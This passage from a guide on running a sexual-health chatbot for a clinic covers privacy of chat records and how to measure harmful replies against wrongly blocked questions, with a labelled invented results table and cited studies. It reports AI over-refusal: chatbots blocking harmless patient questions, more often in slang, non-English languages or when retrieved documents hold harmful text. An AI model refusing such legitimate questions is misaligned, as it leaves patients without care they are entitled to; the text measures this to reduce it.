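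Frank conversations also leave intimate records. Kaleva and colleagues found no evidence that popular chatbots actively watch users for the authorities, but companies may have to hand over conversations in response to a subpoena. The main US medical privacy law, HIPAA, does not generally protect what people tell a general-purpose chatbot. Copies may remain on the company's systems after a user deletes a conversation. Shared accounts are another risk. One participant used the same account as a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information.

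A service can reduce these risks by not requiring a name, deleting records soon and keeping conversations out of model training. It should tell users this before the first question. Judging whole conversations and reviewing mistakes both require some records, so the clinic has to decide how long it needs them.

### What to measure before launch

A service should count harmful replies and wrongly blocked questions separately, because one figure doesn't predict the other. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a care robot. It found no significant correlation between how often models obeyed the harmful instructions and how often they refused the harmless ones.

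The service should also break down both counts by vocabulary, as in the paired test. To find more harmless questions, it could use the instruction that Dey and colleagues gave GPT-4 for picking out sexual and reproductive health questions from HealthBench. The harmful requests in its test should cover every register, including clinical language.

These invented results cover 300 harmless questions and 100 harmful requests in each register. The last column gives the expected loss per 1,000 messages if 0.5% of them are harmful, *H* = 20 and *B* = 5.

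| Register | Patients wrongly blocked | Harmful requests answered | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | 3 (1%) | 6 (6%) | 56 |
| Plain | 6 (2%) | 4 (4%) | 104 |
| Slang | 30 (10%) | 2 (2%) | 500 |
| Community | 24 (8%) | 3 (3%) | 401 |

The chatbot gives its worst service to patients who use slang, but someone who looked only at harmful replies would think it handled slang best. The average rate of wrong blocks, 5.25%, also hides this. If the clinic loosened the filter for slang so that it wrongly blocked 3% of patients and answered 10% of harmful requests, the expected loss would fall from 500 to about 159.

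Refusals and softened answers need their own columns because a clinic can't fix them by changing a filter. Clinicians should also count dangerous errors in replies to genuine patients, because those errors determine *E*.

Refusals also need to be counted separately for each language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused none of the 400 English questions, but it refused 2% in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili. GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% overall. The study counted only explicit refusals that gave no useful information, so these figures leave out softened answers.

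Software can do much of the counting, but people should read the replies that may be harmful. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two automatic judges agreed almost perfectly about over-refusal (correlation 0.990) but much less about harmful replies (0.356). For a sexual-health service, at least one reader should be a clinician who can tell explicit advice from erotica.

The clinic has to test the finished service, with its own documents, system prompt and filters. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, found that documents added to a prompt can make a model refuse a harmless question, particularly if they contain harmful text. A clinic's leaflet on sexual assault might make the model refuse a question about chlamydia that it would otherwise answer.

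Staff should also trigger every blocked-message notice and follow its instructions, including at 11 p.m. on a Saturday. If nobody answers the listed phone number then, the notice should list a different one.
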